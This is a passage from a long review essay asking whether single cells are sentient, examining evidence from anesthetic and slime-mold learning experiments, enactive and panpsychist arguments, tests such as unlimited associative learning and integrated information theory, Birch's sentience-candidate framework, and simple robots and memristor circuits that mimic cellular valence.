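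The CBC's supporters have proposed physical structures that might underlie sentience. Thompson lists three from Baluška and Reber: electrically excitable membranes, the fibers of the cell's internal skeleton, and certain proteins with fivefold symmetry. Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) continue this work in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*. *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe* summarizes their proposal as two "nanobrains", one in the outer membrane and the other in a complex that includes the envelope of the nucleus. Bacteria have no nucleus, so the second nanobrain can't explain sentience in the first cells. Thompson also notes that showing a membrane is crucial for sensing would not explain why sensing should feel like anything.

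Woodruff also objects that a foundation for feeling shared by all life should have left a genetic trace. Hox genes, for example, control body layout in animals as different as flies and people, but the genes for bacterial chemotaxis are not so widely shared. This counts against the idea that feeling began with chemotaxis. The objection is weaker if feeling depends on something more general, such as an excitable membrane, since all cells have membranes and different genes can serve the same function.

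The continuity argument makes it reasonable to ask whether cells feel, even without a solution to the dilemma. But it gives little reason to answer yes, because the ignorance it relies on applies to the first cell as much as to the first animal.

### The argument from anesthetics

Anesthetics affect plants and single-celled organisms as well as people. Baluška and Reber think sentience may be the only explanation for this behavior, but critics question nearly every step of their argument.

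| Step in the argument | Reply |
|---|---|
| General anesthetics take away feeling in people | True, but they have other effects too |
| Anesthetics also stop plants and single cells from responding | True of many, though Thompson treats the case of bacteria as still to be shown |
| They do this by removing the same thing in every organism | They may act on molecules that cells have whether or not they feel |
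| So plants and single cells have feelings to lose | This follows only if the third step is right |

Robinson and colleagues list the main targets of anesthetics in people, including ion channels, receptors for several signaling chemicals, and microtubules, which are part of the cell's skeleton. Plants have many of the same elements, so it is unsurprising that anesthetics affect them too. Common anesthetics can even stop plant cells from dividing, but hardly anyone would take this as evidence that the cells feel division.

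Reber and colleagues also ask why wounded plants would make anesthetics if they felt no pain. According to Robinson and colleagues, plants use these substances to poison or sedate the animals that eat them. The plant stores the substances in compartments or specialized cells that release them only when broken, and barriers protect the neighboring living cells. The substances therefore don't relieve the plant, and making them is not a sign that it feels pain.

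A lost response is weak evidence of lost experience, even in people. Surgical patients often receive a muscle relaxant along with the anesthetic, and if the anesthetic is too light, a patient may be awake and in pain but unable to move. Similarly, if a drugged cell stopped moving, an observer couldn't tell whether the drug had stopped any feeling or only the movement.

Stefan Kippenberger and colleagues tried to study learning instead of movement in *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*. Their plasmodia crawled through five Y-shaped forks in a row. The first four forks each had an oat flake at the end of the left branch, and the fifth had no food. In 50 runs the flakes contained propofol, a common general anesthetic, and in another 50 they contained only the drug's fatty carrier liquid. The team recorded which branch end the plasmodium reached first and excluded ties.

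| Fork | Food on the left | Went left, flakes without propofol | Went left, flakes with propofol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 79 percent | 73 percent |
| 3 | Yes | 79 percent | 54 percent |
| 4 | Yes | 71 percent | 59 percent |
| 5 | No | 41 percent | 57 percent |

The preference for the left was statistically significant at the second, third and fourth forks without propofol, but only at the second with it. The team presents these preliminary results as a sign that propofol depresses learning and memory.

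Only the fifth fork tests memory alone, because at the others a plasmodium could have followed the food's chemical trace. At the fifth, the plasmodia that had received no propofol showed no significant preference. The researchers suggest they may have been full by then, but even so, the experiment provides no evidence of a memory that propofol could remove. The flakes were also always on the left, so a general tendency to turn left could have contributed to the earlier preference.

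Propofol also repels slime molds. When the team put a drop of propofol at the end of one branch of a single fork and a drop of the fatty liquid at the other, without oats, three quarters of the plasmodia went to the fatty liquid. The plasmodia might therefore have approached the drugged flakes less often just because the flakes were less attractive. Kippenberger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from an effect on memory. They found gene products in *Physarum* that resemble one type of GABA receptor, but could not say whether *Physarum* has the type that propofol is thought to act on.

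A better experiment would train plasmodia without the drug, expose half of them to it over their whole bodies, and then test all of them on clean agar without food. Researchers would first have to show that undrugged plasmodia remember which way to turn. Even a clear loss of memory would not show a loss of experience, because people under light sedation can hold a conversation and later remember none of it.

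### The argument from self-production

Thompson is more interested in a philosophical argument from the enactive approach, a school that explains mind by the activity of living things. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced its central term, *autopoiesis* (self-production), to define life, and their standard example is a cell. Reactions inside the cell make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. The cell constantly replaces its molecules, but the network of reactions that makes them persists and keeps itself distinct from its surroundings.

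Self-production is not quite enough for life, since the synthetic membranes that renew themselves without a metabolism also achieve it. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, a system's ability to detect whether it is moving toward or away from the conditions in which it would fall apart, and to act accordingly. Suppose a cell needs at least 10 units of energy to keep renewing its membrane. An adaptive cell responds when its supply drops from 40 to 20, perhaps by swimming elsewhere, because it may be too late to react once the supply reaches 10.

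According to enactive philosophers, such a cell *makes sense* of its world. Sugar is only a molecule until something needs it to go on existing, and then it becomes good for that thing. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that a living cell's constant need to renew itself gives it a concern for its own existence and a subjective point of view. With some simplification, Thompson sets out how this could lead to biopsychism:

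1. Anything that maintains itself under threat of falling apart, and regulates itself accordingly, responds to some conditions as better for it and to others as worse.
2. Every living cell does this.
3. Responding to conditions as better or worse involves feeling drawn to some and repelled by others.
4. So every living cell feels.

Thompson accepts the first two premises, which are basic principles of his school, but finds no adequate support for the third. The meaning of "responding to value" doesn't include feeling, since we can describe a cell that avoids what would destroy it and feels nothing, without contradicting ourselves. The third premise can't be defended as the best explanation either, as long as biologists can explain what the cell does without it. He says Jonas and Varela never explain why a purposeful living thing should also feel.

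It is easy to overlook the gap between responding and feeling, as Varela did in a 1987 conversation with the Dalai Lama. He said that an amoeba has no consciousness of pain or pleasure, but that because it distinguishes what it likes from what it doesn't, "there is sentience." The biologist Lynn Margulis, who held that every cell is conscious, described consciousness at its simplest as awareness of the outside world. Thompson replies that if awareness means only that the cell responds, her claim is true but irrelevant to feeling, and that if it means feeling, she has stated a conviction without arguing for it.

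He also objects that, in the enactive account, sense-making comes from a broader kind of self-maintenance, of which a cell is only one example. Immune systems and insect colonies may have it too, but people don't usually think of either as an individual that feels. If all life feels, something beyond sense-making must be responsible.

Thompson also considers a philosophical argument from Jonas, who wrote that "life can be known only by life", meaning that we could never recognize a bacterium as a living individual through physics and chemistry alone. On this view, we recognize it as one because we know from our own case what being alive is like, and that includes feeling. We therefore have reason to attribute some feeling to everything we recognize as alive. However, we may need an experience to recognize something that doesn't have that experience itself. Someone who had never been angry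 might not understand a drawing of an angry face, even though the drawing feels no anger.

### Why the case for animals is also incomplete

Thompson finds the case for biopsychism inconclusive and then considers the view that only animals feel. He once argued that only animals with nervous systems are sentient, but he no longer finds his reasons compelling. One was that feeling something requires the ability to form intentions about it. He now thinks this confuses having a feeling with knowing that one has it.

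Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who tie consciousness to animal learning, argue that people unconsciously do many of the things bacteria do, such as evaluating stimuli and coordinating movements. Thompson replies that a person's unconscious adjustments of posture are part of the life of a conscious being, so they don't show that a bacterium, which has no other way of acting, also acts without awareness. His point is fair, but it only answers an argument against bacterial feeling and gives no evidence for it.

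Another proposal ties sentience to the electrical excitability of neurons, which paramecia, amoebae and swimming bacteria share. Neurons differ from these cells in that large numbers of them connect and fire together, producing electrical fields that change as a person wakes or falls asleep. The two sides disagree about whether feeling requires this.

Thompson thinks that both sides face a circular problem. Scientists need a tested theory of feeling to find out which organisms feel, but to test a theory they must already have some idea of which organisms feel. His example is Godfrey-Smith, who sees no feeling when he looks at bacteria. Thompson has no difficulty seeing it, and says that watching Margulis's films of microbes completely changed his perception of life. Neither impression is evidence that should change the other person's mind.

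But two inconclusive cases may differ in strength. Robinson and colleagues point out that in people, injury to certain brain regions can permanently remove consciousness, and stimulating such regions can produce sensations. These findings don't depend on any assumption about bacteria, and they show that the feelings people report depend on how nerve cells work together. This strengthens the usual inference from similar brains to similar feelings. Biopsychists have no comparable starting point, because no one has compared a cell known to feel with one known not to.

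Ginsburg and Jablonka complain that the link between a cell's stress responses and feeling is "an axiom, not an argument". Thompson replies that scientists may adopt an axiom if it leads them to new models and experiments that improve their understanding. Biopsychism has not yet done well by that standard. The studies of habituation in *Stentor*, methylation in *E. coli* and feeding choices in *Physarum* did not need the assumption that cells feel. The assumption would become more attractive if it predicted something about cells that we would not expect from an unfeeling mechanism.

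### Panpsychism and proto-experience

Panpsychists approach the question from the other direction. If feeling can't arise from wholly unfeeling matter, then perhaps matter was never wholly unfeeling. Applied to cells, the argument runs as follows:

1. Experience exists, and arrangements of matter with no experience at all could not produce it.
2. So the basic constituents of matter have some form of experience, however slight.
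3. A cell consists of such constituents.
4. So there is experience, or proto-experience, in a cell.

The first premise is as hard to establish as the corresponding step in the Emergentist's Dilemma. If it is true, the conclusion applies equally to a grain of salt, a drop of water and a dead *Paramecium*. Panpsychists therefore can't use chemotaxis or memory as evidence, because atoms would have their proto-experience whatever the cell did. The CBC's defenders reject panpsychism. Reber and colleagues say that consciousness requires a membrane, a way for the cell to take in and assess information as a whole, and a memory it can use, and that only living cells have all three.

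The conclusion also doesn't establish that the cell itself feels, because the experience in it might belong only to its parts. A stadium full of people watching a match is not itself watching the match. Panpsychists generally hold that a rock has no experience of its own, even if its particles do. A cell could likewise have proto-experience in its molecules without having any experience as a whole. Proto-experience also need not be pleasant or unpleasant, although Haeckel, who favored panpsychism, attributed pleasure and pain to all matter.

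The *combination problem* is the question of how small experiences form a larger one. Greg Rosenberg prefers to ask why the boundaries of experience lie where they do, for example around an animal rather than half of it or its whole herd. Thompson suggests that autopoiesis could set these boundaries. Unlike rocks, cells and the organisms they form make and maintain themselves as distinct individuals. One could then hold that all matter has elementary sentience but only living things are sentient individuals, which makes panpsychism compatible with biopsychism.

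This gives a cell the special standing that panpsychism alone does not, but only by adding a biological principle. The main difficulty also remains, because a self-made membrane explains why molecules stay together and work as a unit, but not why their experiences, if they have any, should become one experience.

Biopsychists face the same difficulty one level up, because a human body consists of trillions of living cells. If each cell feels, it is unclear why the person also feels, and why the person doesn't notice the cells' feelings. Critics of the CBC object that reflexes and other unconscious processes in the nervous system would be impossible if every nerve cell were conscious. Reber and Baluška reply that each cell keeps its own sentience and also contributes to that of the whole. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's remark that we hear the roar of the sea without picking out the sound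 of any single wave. The reply is consistent, since a nerve cell could feel something that the person doesn't. But it also means that nothing a person reports, or fails to report, could be evidence for or against feeling in their cells.

A biopsychist has to say whether two subjects become one when two slime mold plasmodia fuse, and whether one becomes two when a researcher cuts the fused body apart. Biologists can describe how fluid mixes and habituation spreads without deciding how many subjects there are.

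### A speculative mechanism for bacteria

A few authors have tried to say which process in a cell might produce experience, whose felt qualities, such as the blueness of blue, are called *qualia*. Norris (2021), in *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems*, starts from the problem of how a bacterium coordinates its components. It has thousands of genes, proteins and other components, but only some are active at any time. The active ones must work well together and be consistent with what the cell was doing before. A cell that switched on its genes for coping with heat and with cold at the same time would lose out to its competitors.

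Norris compares this to choosing an amateur football team. People who played last week are likely to play again, partly because they have already arranged their travel. But the players must also suit each other, so the choice of goalkeeper may affect who else is picked. Norris calls the competition between these two pressures "competitive coherence" and proposes that each new state a living system reaches this way corresponds to a felt quality.

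To illustrate the selection process, Norris wrote a program with 100 elements, three of them active at a time. It had to answer the repeating series of inputs 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 with the outputs 100, 99, 99, 100, 98. The input 2 requires 99 the first time and 100 the second, so the program could succeed only by taking account of what had come before. It learned the task when the two pressures competed for each place, but not when Norris added their scores.

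The program supports the idea that this kind of competition can produce flexible, history-dependent behavior. It does not support the further claim about qualia. Norris does not say that the program had any, so the patterns of connection are not enough for qualia, and Norris gives no independent way to tell when a living system with such patterns feels something. The hypothesis also covers levels from molecules to the whole planet, and Norris allows that qualia may influence only the highest of these levels. If so, a bacterium's qualia would not affect its behavior, and no behavioral experiment could detect them.

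## Proposed tests for sentience applied to cells

Some researchers have proposed tests for sentience based on the idea that it affects what an organism can do, or that it depends on a kind of organization they can look for. These tests have to require more than learning and avoidance, because people and animals seem to do both without any experience they can report.

### Learning without reported experience

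A rat's spinal cord can learn after a surgeon has severed it from the brain. In *Sparing of Descending Axons Rescues Interneuron Plasticity in the Lumbar Cord*, Hansen, Faw and colleagues (2016) cut the spinal cords of 16 rats high in the back and tested the animals a day later. Each rat rested in a tube with its hind legs hanging over salt water. When one leg hung straight, an electrode on its paw touched the water and completed a circuit that shocked a muscle in that leg. The shock made the leg bend, which lifted the paw out of the water and ended the shock.

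For eight rats, called masters, the position of the leg controlled the shock. Each of the other eight was yoked to a master and received the same shocks, regardless of its own leg's position. For each minute of a half-hour session, the team divided the number of seconds the paw spent out of the water by the number of responses plus one. A rat that lifted its paw four times and held it up for a total of 50 seconds would score 10, and one that never lowered it would score 60. The masters averaged 37 and the yoked rats 6.5. Since both groups got the same shocks, the masters' spinal cords must have learned the link between leg position and shock.

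According to *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*, masters later relearn the response faster than rats that were never shocked learn it. Yoked rats fail to learn for more than a day, even when their leg position does control the shock. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* reports that the response is reinforced by the start of the shock, not its end, which is evidence against the idea that a master holds up its leg because it feels relief when the shock stops.

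People with a completely severed spinal cord may pull a foot away from a pinprick they say they can't feel. But the injury also cuts the lower cord off from speech, so their reports show that they don't feel the pinprick, not whether the lower cord does. Hardly any researcher thinks it does, but this is an inference from what brains do, not an observation.

People with intact nervous systems also seem to learn about things they don't notice. In *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, Lipp, Kempnich and colleagues (2014) masked pictures of snakes and wallabies so that people were not aware of them, and still conditioned fear responses to both. *Subliminal Emotional Faces Elicit Predominantly Right-Lateralized Amygdala Activation* pooled 22 publications (796 participants) on the brain's response to emotional faces that people did not consciously see.

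In these studies, a missing report is weak evidence of missing experience. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* found that most studies of learning without awareness were too small to detect slight awareness. If people can tell hidden pictures apart 55 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected by chance, a test of 400 guesses will miss this about half the time. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, warns against picking out the participants who scored at chance and calling them unaware, because someone who sees enough to be right 60 percent of the time will still get ten or fewer out of 20 right about a quarter of the time.

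Immune memory is a clearer case of retention that people don't notice. For years after an infection or a vaccination, a person carries cells that respond faster to the same microbe. The immune system even responds to pairings. A T cell that meets a foreign protein along with signs of danger multiplies, while one that meets the protein alone tends to become unresponsive. This memory lasts far longer than any researchers have found in *Stentor*, so the length of a memory is a poor sign of feeling, unless immune cells feel something.

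### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka think that one advanced kind of learning indicates consciousness. They adapted their method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life without first settling what life is. He listed capacities that together are enough for life, such as metabolism and reproduction, and looked for a single capacity that could not have evolved without all of them. He chose heredity that can vary in open-ended ways.

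*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) lists eight hallmarks of consciousness, including selective attention, perceiving an object as a whole, integrating information over time, and distinguishing oneself from the world. It proposes *unlimited associative learning*, which has five features, as the single marker of consciousness.

| Feature | What a cell would have to do | Closest result so far |
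|---|---|---|
| Compound signals | Learn that light and vibration together predict a shock, though neither does alone | None |
| New signals | Learn about a signal that meant nothing to it before | Perhaps *Paramecium*, which came to avoid a vibration paired with shock |
| Second-order conditioning | After learning that vibration predicts shock, learn that light predicts vibration | None |
| Trace conditioning | Learn despite a gap between the signal and what follows | *Stentor* received taps a second apart, but no one has shown that it linked them |
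| Flexible revaluation | Quickly change its response when the signal's value changes | Amoebae lost their preference for the anode, but possibly by forgetting |

No cell has met this standard, and the evidence for even simple association in cells is disputed. Limited memory capacity may be one obstacle. A cell that could detect 20 features would face more than a million possible combinations (2²⁰), while *E. coli* has just over 4,000 genes. A cell with that many genes could not keep a separate memory gene for every combination, so it would have to reuse the same parts for many associations, as networks of neurons do.

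Failing this test is not evidence that a cell is unconscious. Birch and colleagues offer only a positive marker, which can support a claim of consciousness but can't refute one. They invite biopsychists to propose a simpler marker that a single cell could have, and to show that it requires capacities sufficient for consciousness. Replying to critics in *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch (2021) declined to add a negative marker that would rule out plants. But in *Consciousness*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) now write that evolved "cognitive-neuronal processes" *constitute* minimal experience. That stronger claim implies that cells lack experience, but the learning test alone doesn't establish it.

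The marker itself still needs testing, which is possible only in people because they can report what they consciously see. Birch and colleagues predict that people will be unable to learn in these advanced ways about stimuli they don't consciously see, though simpler conditioning may still work. The fear conditioning to hidden pictures of snakes and wallabies fits this prediction. If people showed second-order conditioning with hidden compound pictures, and the researchers had checked awareness properly, the result would cast serious doubt on the marker.

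### Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt use both anatomy and behavior to judge whether an animal is sentient. They look for elaborate sense organs, several levels of neurons that process sensory information, and signals that run in both directions between those levels. They also look for neural maps, in which neighboring neurons represent neighboring points in the world or on the body. For pleasant and unpleasant feelings, their main behavioral criterion is operant learning, in which an animal learns a new action because of its good or bad results. They think the first vertebrates and arthropods had already evolved this kind of consciousness.

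A cell has no neurons, so it can't meet the anatomical criteria, but it could in principle meet the behavioral one. The best candidates are the amoebae that returned to the anode, if the sign of food they had found there acted as a reward.

*Debunking a myth*, which Mallatt co-wrote, states that cells are capable only of nonassociative learning. The *Paramecium* experiment with vibration and shock makes that doubtful. But Pavlovian conditioning would not satisfy Feinberg and Mallatt, who require an action that is new to the animal rather than an adjusted reflex. The rat experiments show why they need this restriction, since a severed spinal cord also changes its behavior based on the results of that behavior.

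### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed, most of the brain's work is unconscious. Specialized systems for perception, memory, evaluation and movement compete to get their information into a central workspace. The winning information becomes conscious when the workspace sends it to all of these systems and others.

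In *E. coli*, many receptors influence a single protein, CheY, which then diffuses to all the motors. This resembles a broadcast, but Birch (2024) emphasizes in *The Edge of Sentience* that a global workspace "is not just any broadcast mechanism." The receptors' signals add together instead of competing for entry, and CheY doesn't carry a winning signal back to separate systems for memory and evaluation.

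*Physarum* comes closer to passing. In plasmodia trapped by light, different directions of contraction competed for over an hour until one prevailed and the whole body followed it. But the competition was between patches of much the same material rather than specialized systems with different kinds of information to share. To pass, a cell would need several such systems, a bottleneck that admits only some of their information, and a broadcast that changes what each system does next. Researchers have not found this arrangement in any cell.

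### Integrated information theory

Cells may be more likely to count as conscious under integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed. The theory identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much more a system's present state constrains its past and future states than its parts do separately. Two switches that copy each other have some Φ, while a chain of switches has none if its signals run only one way.

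The theory also requires a conscious system to have more Φ than the smaller and larger systems it overlaps with. A bacterium has many feedback loops, including the methylation loop that adjusts its receptors, so its Φ is probably above zero. But Φ might be highest in one cluster of receptors, in which case the cluster would be conscious rather than the cell. For a cell in an animal's body, Φ might be highest in a whole tissue.

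No one can settle this by calculation, because a cell has too many possible states. A network of just 300 on-off elements has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a bacterium contains millions of protein molecules.

Birch distinguishes *full* from *empirical* integrated information theory. According to Robinson and colleagues' summary of the full theory, any system whose parts interact, even a simple nonliving one, has some consciousness. The empirical version relies only on findings about people, which point to a region at the back of the cortex, so it doesn't support the idea that cells are conscious. Even a cell with high Φ might have only experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, which would make it sentient only in the wider sense.

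### Birch's candidates and priorities

These theories disagree, but people still have to decide how to treat organisms. In Birch (2025), *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, the proposal is to stop asking whether something is sentient and to sort it into one of three classes:

- A *sentience candidate* has enough evidence behind it to make sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough to identify what might harm its welfare and to design precautions.
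- An *investigation priority* falls short of that, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.
- Everything else is neither.

Birch uses "sentience" in the narrower sense of experience that feels good or bad. He describes five views that he thinks everyone should take seriously in practical decisions. The strictest requires brain mechanisms found only in primates. The most inclusive requires only a midbrain or something that does a similar job, such as the central complex in an insect's brain. He classes octopuses, crabs and adult insects as sentience candidates, and snails, spiders and nematode worms as investigation priorities.

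Birch classes single-celled organisms as neither sentience candidates nor investigation priorities. They have nothing like a midbrain, and he finds the behavioral evidence poor. Human activity affects cells, for example through antibiotics, so he must be excluding them as priorities because he thinks more research could not plausibly make them candidates. That judgment could change. Birch accepts sophisticated learning as evidence in animals, so a *Stentor* that showed all five features of unlimited associative learning would be hard to dismiss, even without a brain.

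### Tests built for brains and tests that admit too much

Reber and colleagues object that the standard theories are a poor guide to the simplest form of consciousness because they start from humans, who have the most elaborate form. Robinson and colleagues concede that this could bias the theories against organisms unlike us, but reply that any test has to start with humans because they are the one certain case of consciousness. To reduce the bias, they suggest looking for signs of basic experience in humans, rather than signs of abilities such as self-awareness, and then checking whether other organisms show the same signs.

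This reply supports the case for sentience in bees more than in bacteria, because the signs in people still involve a brain. Birch's range concerns "neural system requirements", so it excludes cells from the start. In a 2026 commentary, the philosopher Farhan Lakhany objects that Birch counts biopsychism among the reasonable positions but then requires evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. Lakhany argues that Birch must either admit all living things as candidates, which would give no practical guidance, or rely on scientific evidence, which means taking a side after all.

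Birch seems to be taking a side, but he has evidence for it. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Yet people born without a cerebellum can develop fairly normally apart from problems with movement, and researchers have found no sign that the cerebellum generates conscious experience. Tens of billions of living, excitable cells are therefore not enough for the kind of experience people report. Birch thinks even a biopsychist can agree that biopsychism is, for now, too speculative to guide policy.

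Reber, Baluška and Miller also claim that bacteria meet criteria for pain that Birch helped devise, if one deletes the references to neurons and replaces "animal" with "organism". Birch checked their sources and found that they cited only Jennings's century-old observations of *Stentor* for avoidance learning and, for decision making, a magazine article that playfully credited *E. coli* with free will. The newer films of *Stentor roeselii* don't show learning either.

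Looser criteria risk counting very simple responses as evidence of sentience. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm with about 300 neurons, will cross a drying surface to reach an attractive smell if it is hungry enough. The philosopher Liz Irvine argues that the worm therefore meets several of the criteria for pain, including trade-offs between needs. Birch replies that hunger dampens the worm's threat detector, probably through a single connection. He would count a trade-off only if the animal represents what it stands to gain or lose, as hermit crabs seem to do when they weigh the quality of their shell against an electric shock.

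By that standard, the slime mold's trade-off between food and light probably fails too, because local reactions can explain it. Birch bases the stricter standard on the principle that a sign of sentience should go beyond what our own unconscious reflexes can do, not on a wish to exclude simple organisms.

Theories that define consciousness by an abstract pattern of processing face a similar difficulty, since very small networks can have the pattern. Michael Herzog and colleagues call this the small network argument. One reply is to accept that such networks are conscious. Birch suggests another reply, which is that the theories are immature and leave out something important. Supporters of cell sentience can't easily use the permissive theories while rejecting their implications for simple devices, as the CBC's defenders would have to, because they would need to explain why the same pattern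 matters only in living things.

### A small probability and a vast number

A small chance of sentience might seem to matter a great deal when there are so many cells. Estimates put the number of bacteria and similar microbes on Earth at about 10³⁰. The expected moral weight of their welfare, measured in human equivalents, is

N × p × w

where N is their number, p the probability that they are sentient, and w the weight of one bacterium's welfare relative to one person's. If p is one in a billion and w is one in a trillion, the result is 10³⁰ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁹. Bacteria would then matter as much as a billion people, even though the argument assumes that they are almost certainly not sentient.

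The result depends on p and w, and no one has a good way to estimate either. If w were 10⁻³⁰ instead of 10⁻¹², all the bacteria on Earth would count for a billionth of one person. On these figures, there is also a 99.9999999 percent chance that no bacteria are suffering.

Even someone who accepted the numbers would not know how to act on them. An antibiotic might distress bacteria or save their descendants from starvation, and sparing one population might leave less food for another. No one knows whether a bacterium's life, if it feels like anything, is more pleasant than unpleasant, so it is unclear whether such actions would do more good or harm.

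The argument also extends to atoms. Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ of them, so if there is a tiny chance that atoms have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, their welfare could outweigh that of all living things. One response is to deny that every kind of experience matters morally. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if everything is conscious and some things still lack moral status, consciousness can't be enough for moral status. This response works better for neutral proto-experience than for pain, because if bacteria did suffer, it would be harder to say that their suffering didn't count.

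Birch's framework rejects the argument at an earlier step, because it requires positive evidence before anyone takes precautions. He thinks being unable to rule out sentience is "too low a bar", since at present it would exclude nothing. Many improbable theories have conflicting practical implications, and decisions would stall if people had to account for all of them. He compares the role of biopsychism in policy to its role in a hospital, where doctors may take organs from a brain-dead donor even though the donor's cells are still alive.

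A defender of the expected-value argument could object that a threshold treats a small probability as if it were zero, however much is at stake. This is a real drawback of Birch's approach, but he claims only enough confidence to set a view aside for now, and he expects people to revise their decisions as evidence comes in. He also presents his duties as a minimum. Jains, who extend the duty of non-harm to all living things, may hold themselves to more. Being a sentience candidate would not guarantee protection. If evidence of sentience were found in dust mites, Birch says, people might still decide that no helpful measure was proportionate.

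*Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, a paper on the risk of suffering in revived brains, is more permissive. It treats theories of consciousness in cells as highly speculative but recommends considering them if doing so is not too burdensome and doesn't weaken existing precautions. For bacteria, that condition would rule out withholding antibiotics from a sick person, who would certainly be harmed for no identifiable benefit. It would allow a trace-conditioning experiment on *Paramecium*, which would require few resources and could show whether a cell should be one of Birch's investigation priorities.

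## Machines that reproduce a cell's valence

Engineers can copy what cells do even though no test of sentience has given a clear result for cells. The richest form of functional valence involves approach and avoidance, sensitivity to internal need, trade-offs between goods, and learning. Machines and simulations can reproduce each of these without a cell's chemistry, but it is harder to build a machine for which the outcome makes any difference.

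### A robot that steers toward light

A small wheeled robot with one light sensor could compare its average reading over the last second with the average over the three seconds before that. It would drive straight on if the reading rose and turn in a random direction if it fell. If the reading stayed the same, the robot would turn now and then so that it didn't drive in a straight line forever in even light.

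If the robot's light readings over three seconds are 40, 42 and 44, and the next is 46, it compares 46 with the average of 42 and keeps going. If it then passes the lamp and reads 41, it compares 41 with the new average of 44 and turns. In a room lit evenly at 46 or at 90, the difference is soon zero, so the robot behaves the same way at either level. *E. coli* makes much the same comparison when it climbs a sugar gradient.

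| | *E. coli* | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the present with the recent past | Yes, using methyl groups | Yes, using stored numbers |
| Keeps going longer when conditions improve | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves alike at any steady level | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| Benefits from what it approaches | Usually, since sugar feeds it | No, unless light charges its battery |
| Responds according to need | Partly, through its energy supply | No |
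| Makes and replaces its own parts | Yes | No |

A programmer could swap "rose" and "fell" in the robot's program, and it would move away from the lamp. That alone doesn't make its valence less genuine than a bacterium's, because a single substitution in a bacterial receptor turned malate from a repellent into an attractant. But unlike the robot, which is no worse off in the dark, a bacterium may starve if it swims the wrong way.

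A solar panel would let the robot use the light, but it would still chase light when its battery was full. It could instead copy the simulated cells of Egbert and colleagues, which steered by their metabolism. If the robot turned often when its battery was full and drove straight when the battery was low, it would linger wherever the light charged it, without needing a light sensor.

Even then, an engineer would have made and arranged all the machine's parts. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) calls such a machine a "tin-can robot", even if its parts are biological. On this view, the machine has nothing at stake because it does not maintain itself through its own activity.

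### Circuits modeled on slime molds

The light-seeking robot's memory lasts only four seconds. Slime molds exposed to regular cold spells slowed down again when the next one was due. In *Memristive model of amoeba's learning*, Pershin, La Fontaine and Di Ventra (2008) simulated an electronic circuit that does something similar. A small positive input voltage stands for comfortable conditions, a negative pulse stands for a cold, dry spell, and the output voltage stands for the slime mold's speed.

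A coil and a capacitor in the circuit pass energy back and forth at a natural rhythm of about 8.9 seconds. Next to the capacitor is a memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the voltages it has previously experienced. The circuit anticipates a pulse in four steps:

1. In comfortable conditions, the memristor's resistance stays low, at 3 ohms, and any oscillation dies away quickly.
2. Three cold pulses arrive in time with the natural rhythm. Like well-timed pushes on a swing, each adds to the effect of the last.
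3. The voltage across the memristor passes a threshold of 2.5 volts. Beyond this, its resistance changes much faster, up to a maximum of 20 ohms.
4. The pulses stop, but the higher resistance lets the oscillation last longer, so the output dips when the next pulse would have come.

Irregular pulses had much less effect because they did not build on one another. A single later pulse produced several dips in a circuit that had received regular pulses, but no significant dip after irregular ones. According to the circuit's equations, about 8 percent of an oscillation remains after a full cycle at the highest resistance and about 2 percent at the lowest. The memory is therefore a change in how long the circuit keeps oscillating, with no separate record of each pulse.

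Pershin and colleagues conjectured that the memristor corresponds to the slime mold's gel, which turns to liquid under pressure and opens channels that can remain after the pressure ends. Their circuit learned only intervals of about 8 to 10 seconds, close to its own rhythm. A follow-up, *Memory models of adaptive behaviour* (2013), developed versions with many oscillators or a single adaptive one. It concluded that there were too few slime mold experiments to support or reject the models' assumptions.

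The circuit reproduces anticipation without valence. A negative voltage counts as "bad weather" only because the researchers assigned it that role. The circuit doesn't avoid the voltage, and slowing down doesn't protect the circuit from anything.

A more recent model comes closer to a choice. Proverbio and Giordano (2026), in *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum*, represented a maze as a network in which each corridor is a memristor and a capacitor side by side. Current stands for the flow of fluid through the slime mold. In the ideal case, a corridor carries no flow until the pressure across it reaches a threshold, and the flows settle into the pattern that minimizes

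Σ V × |i|

where V is a corridor's threshold, i is the flow through it, and the sum covers all corridors. If one route has thresholds of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and another has 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, their costs per unit of flow are 1.5 and 1.9, so all the fluid takes the first route. With ordinary resistors of the same values, about 56 percent would take the first and 44 percent the second. The researchers proved that a single best path requires a nonlinear response of this kind. In their simulations, responses further from the ideal threshold left several branches, and a linear response spread fluid everywhere.

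Light could make a corridor less favorable in this model, so the path would depend on both distance and exposure. But Proverbio and Giordano acknowledge that the model can't distinguish movement toward food from movement away from light. It also starts after the slime mold has explored the maze, and it doesn't represent hunger. The final path depends on the thresholds and the flow entering the maze, so although the model uses memristors, it gives no reason to think that choosing the path requires a memory of earlier choices.

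### Reward computed from need

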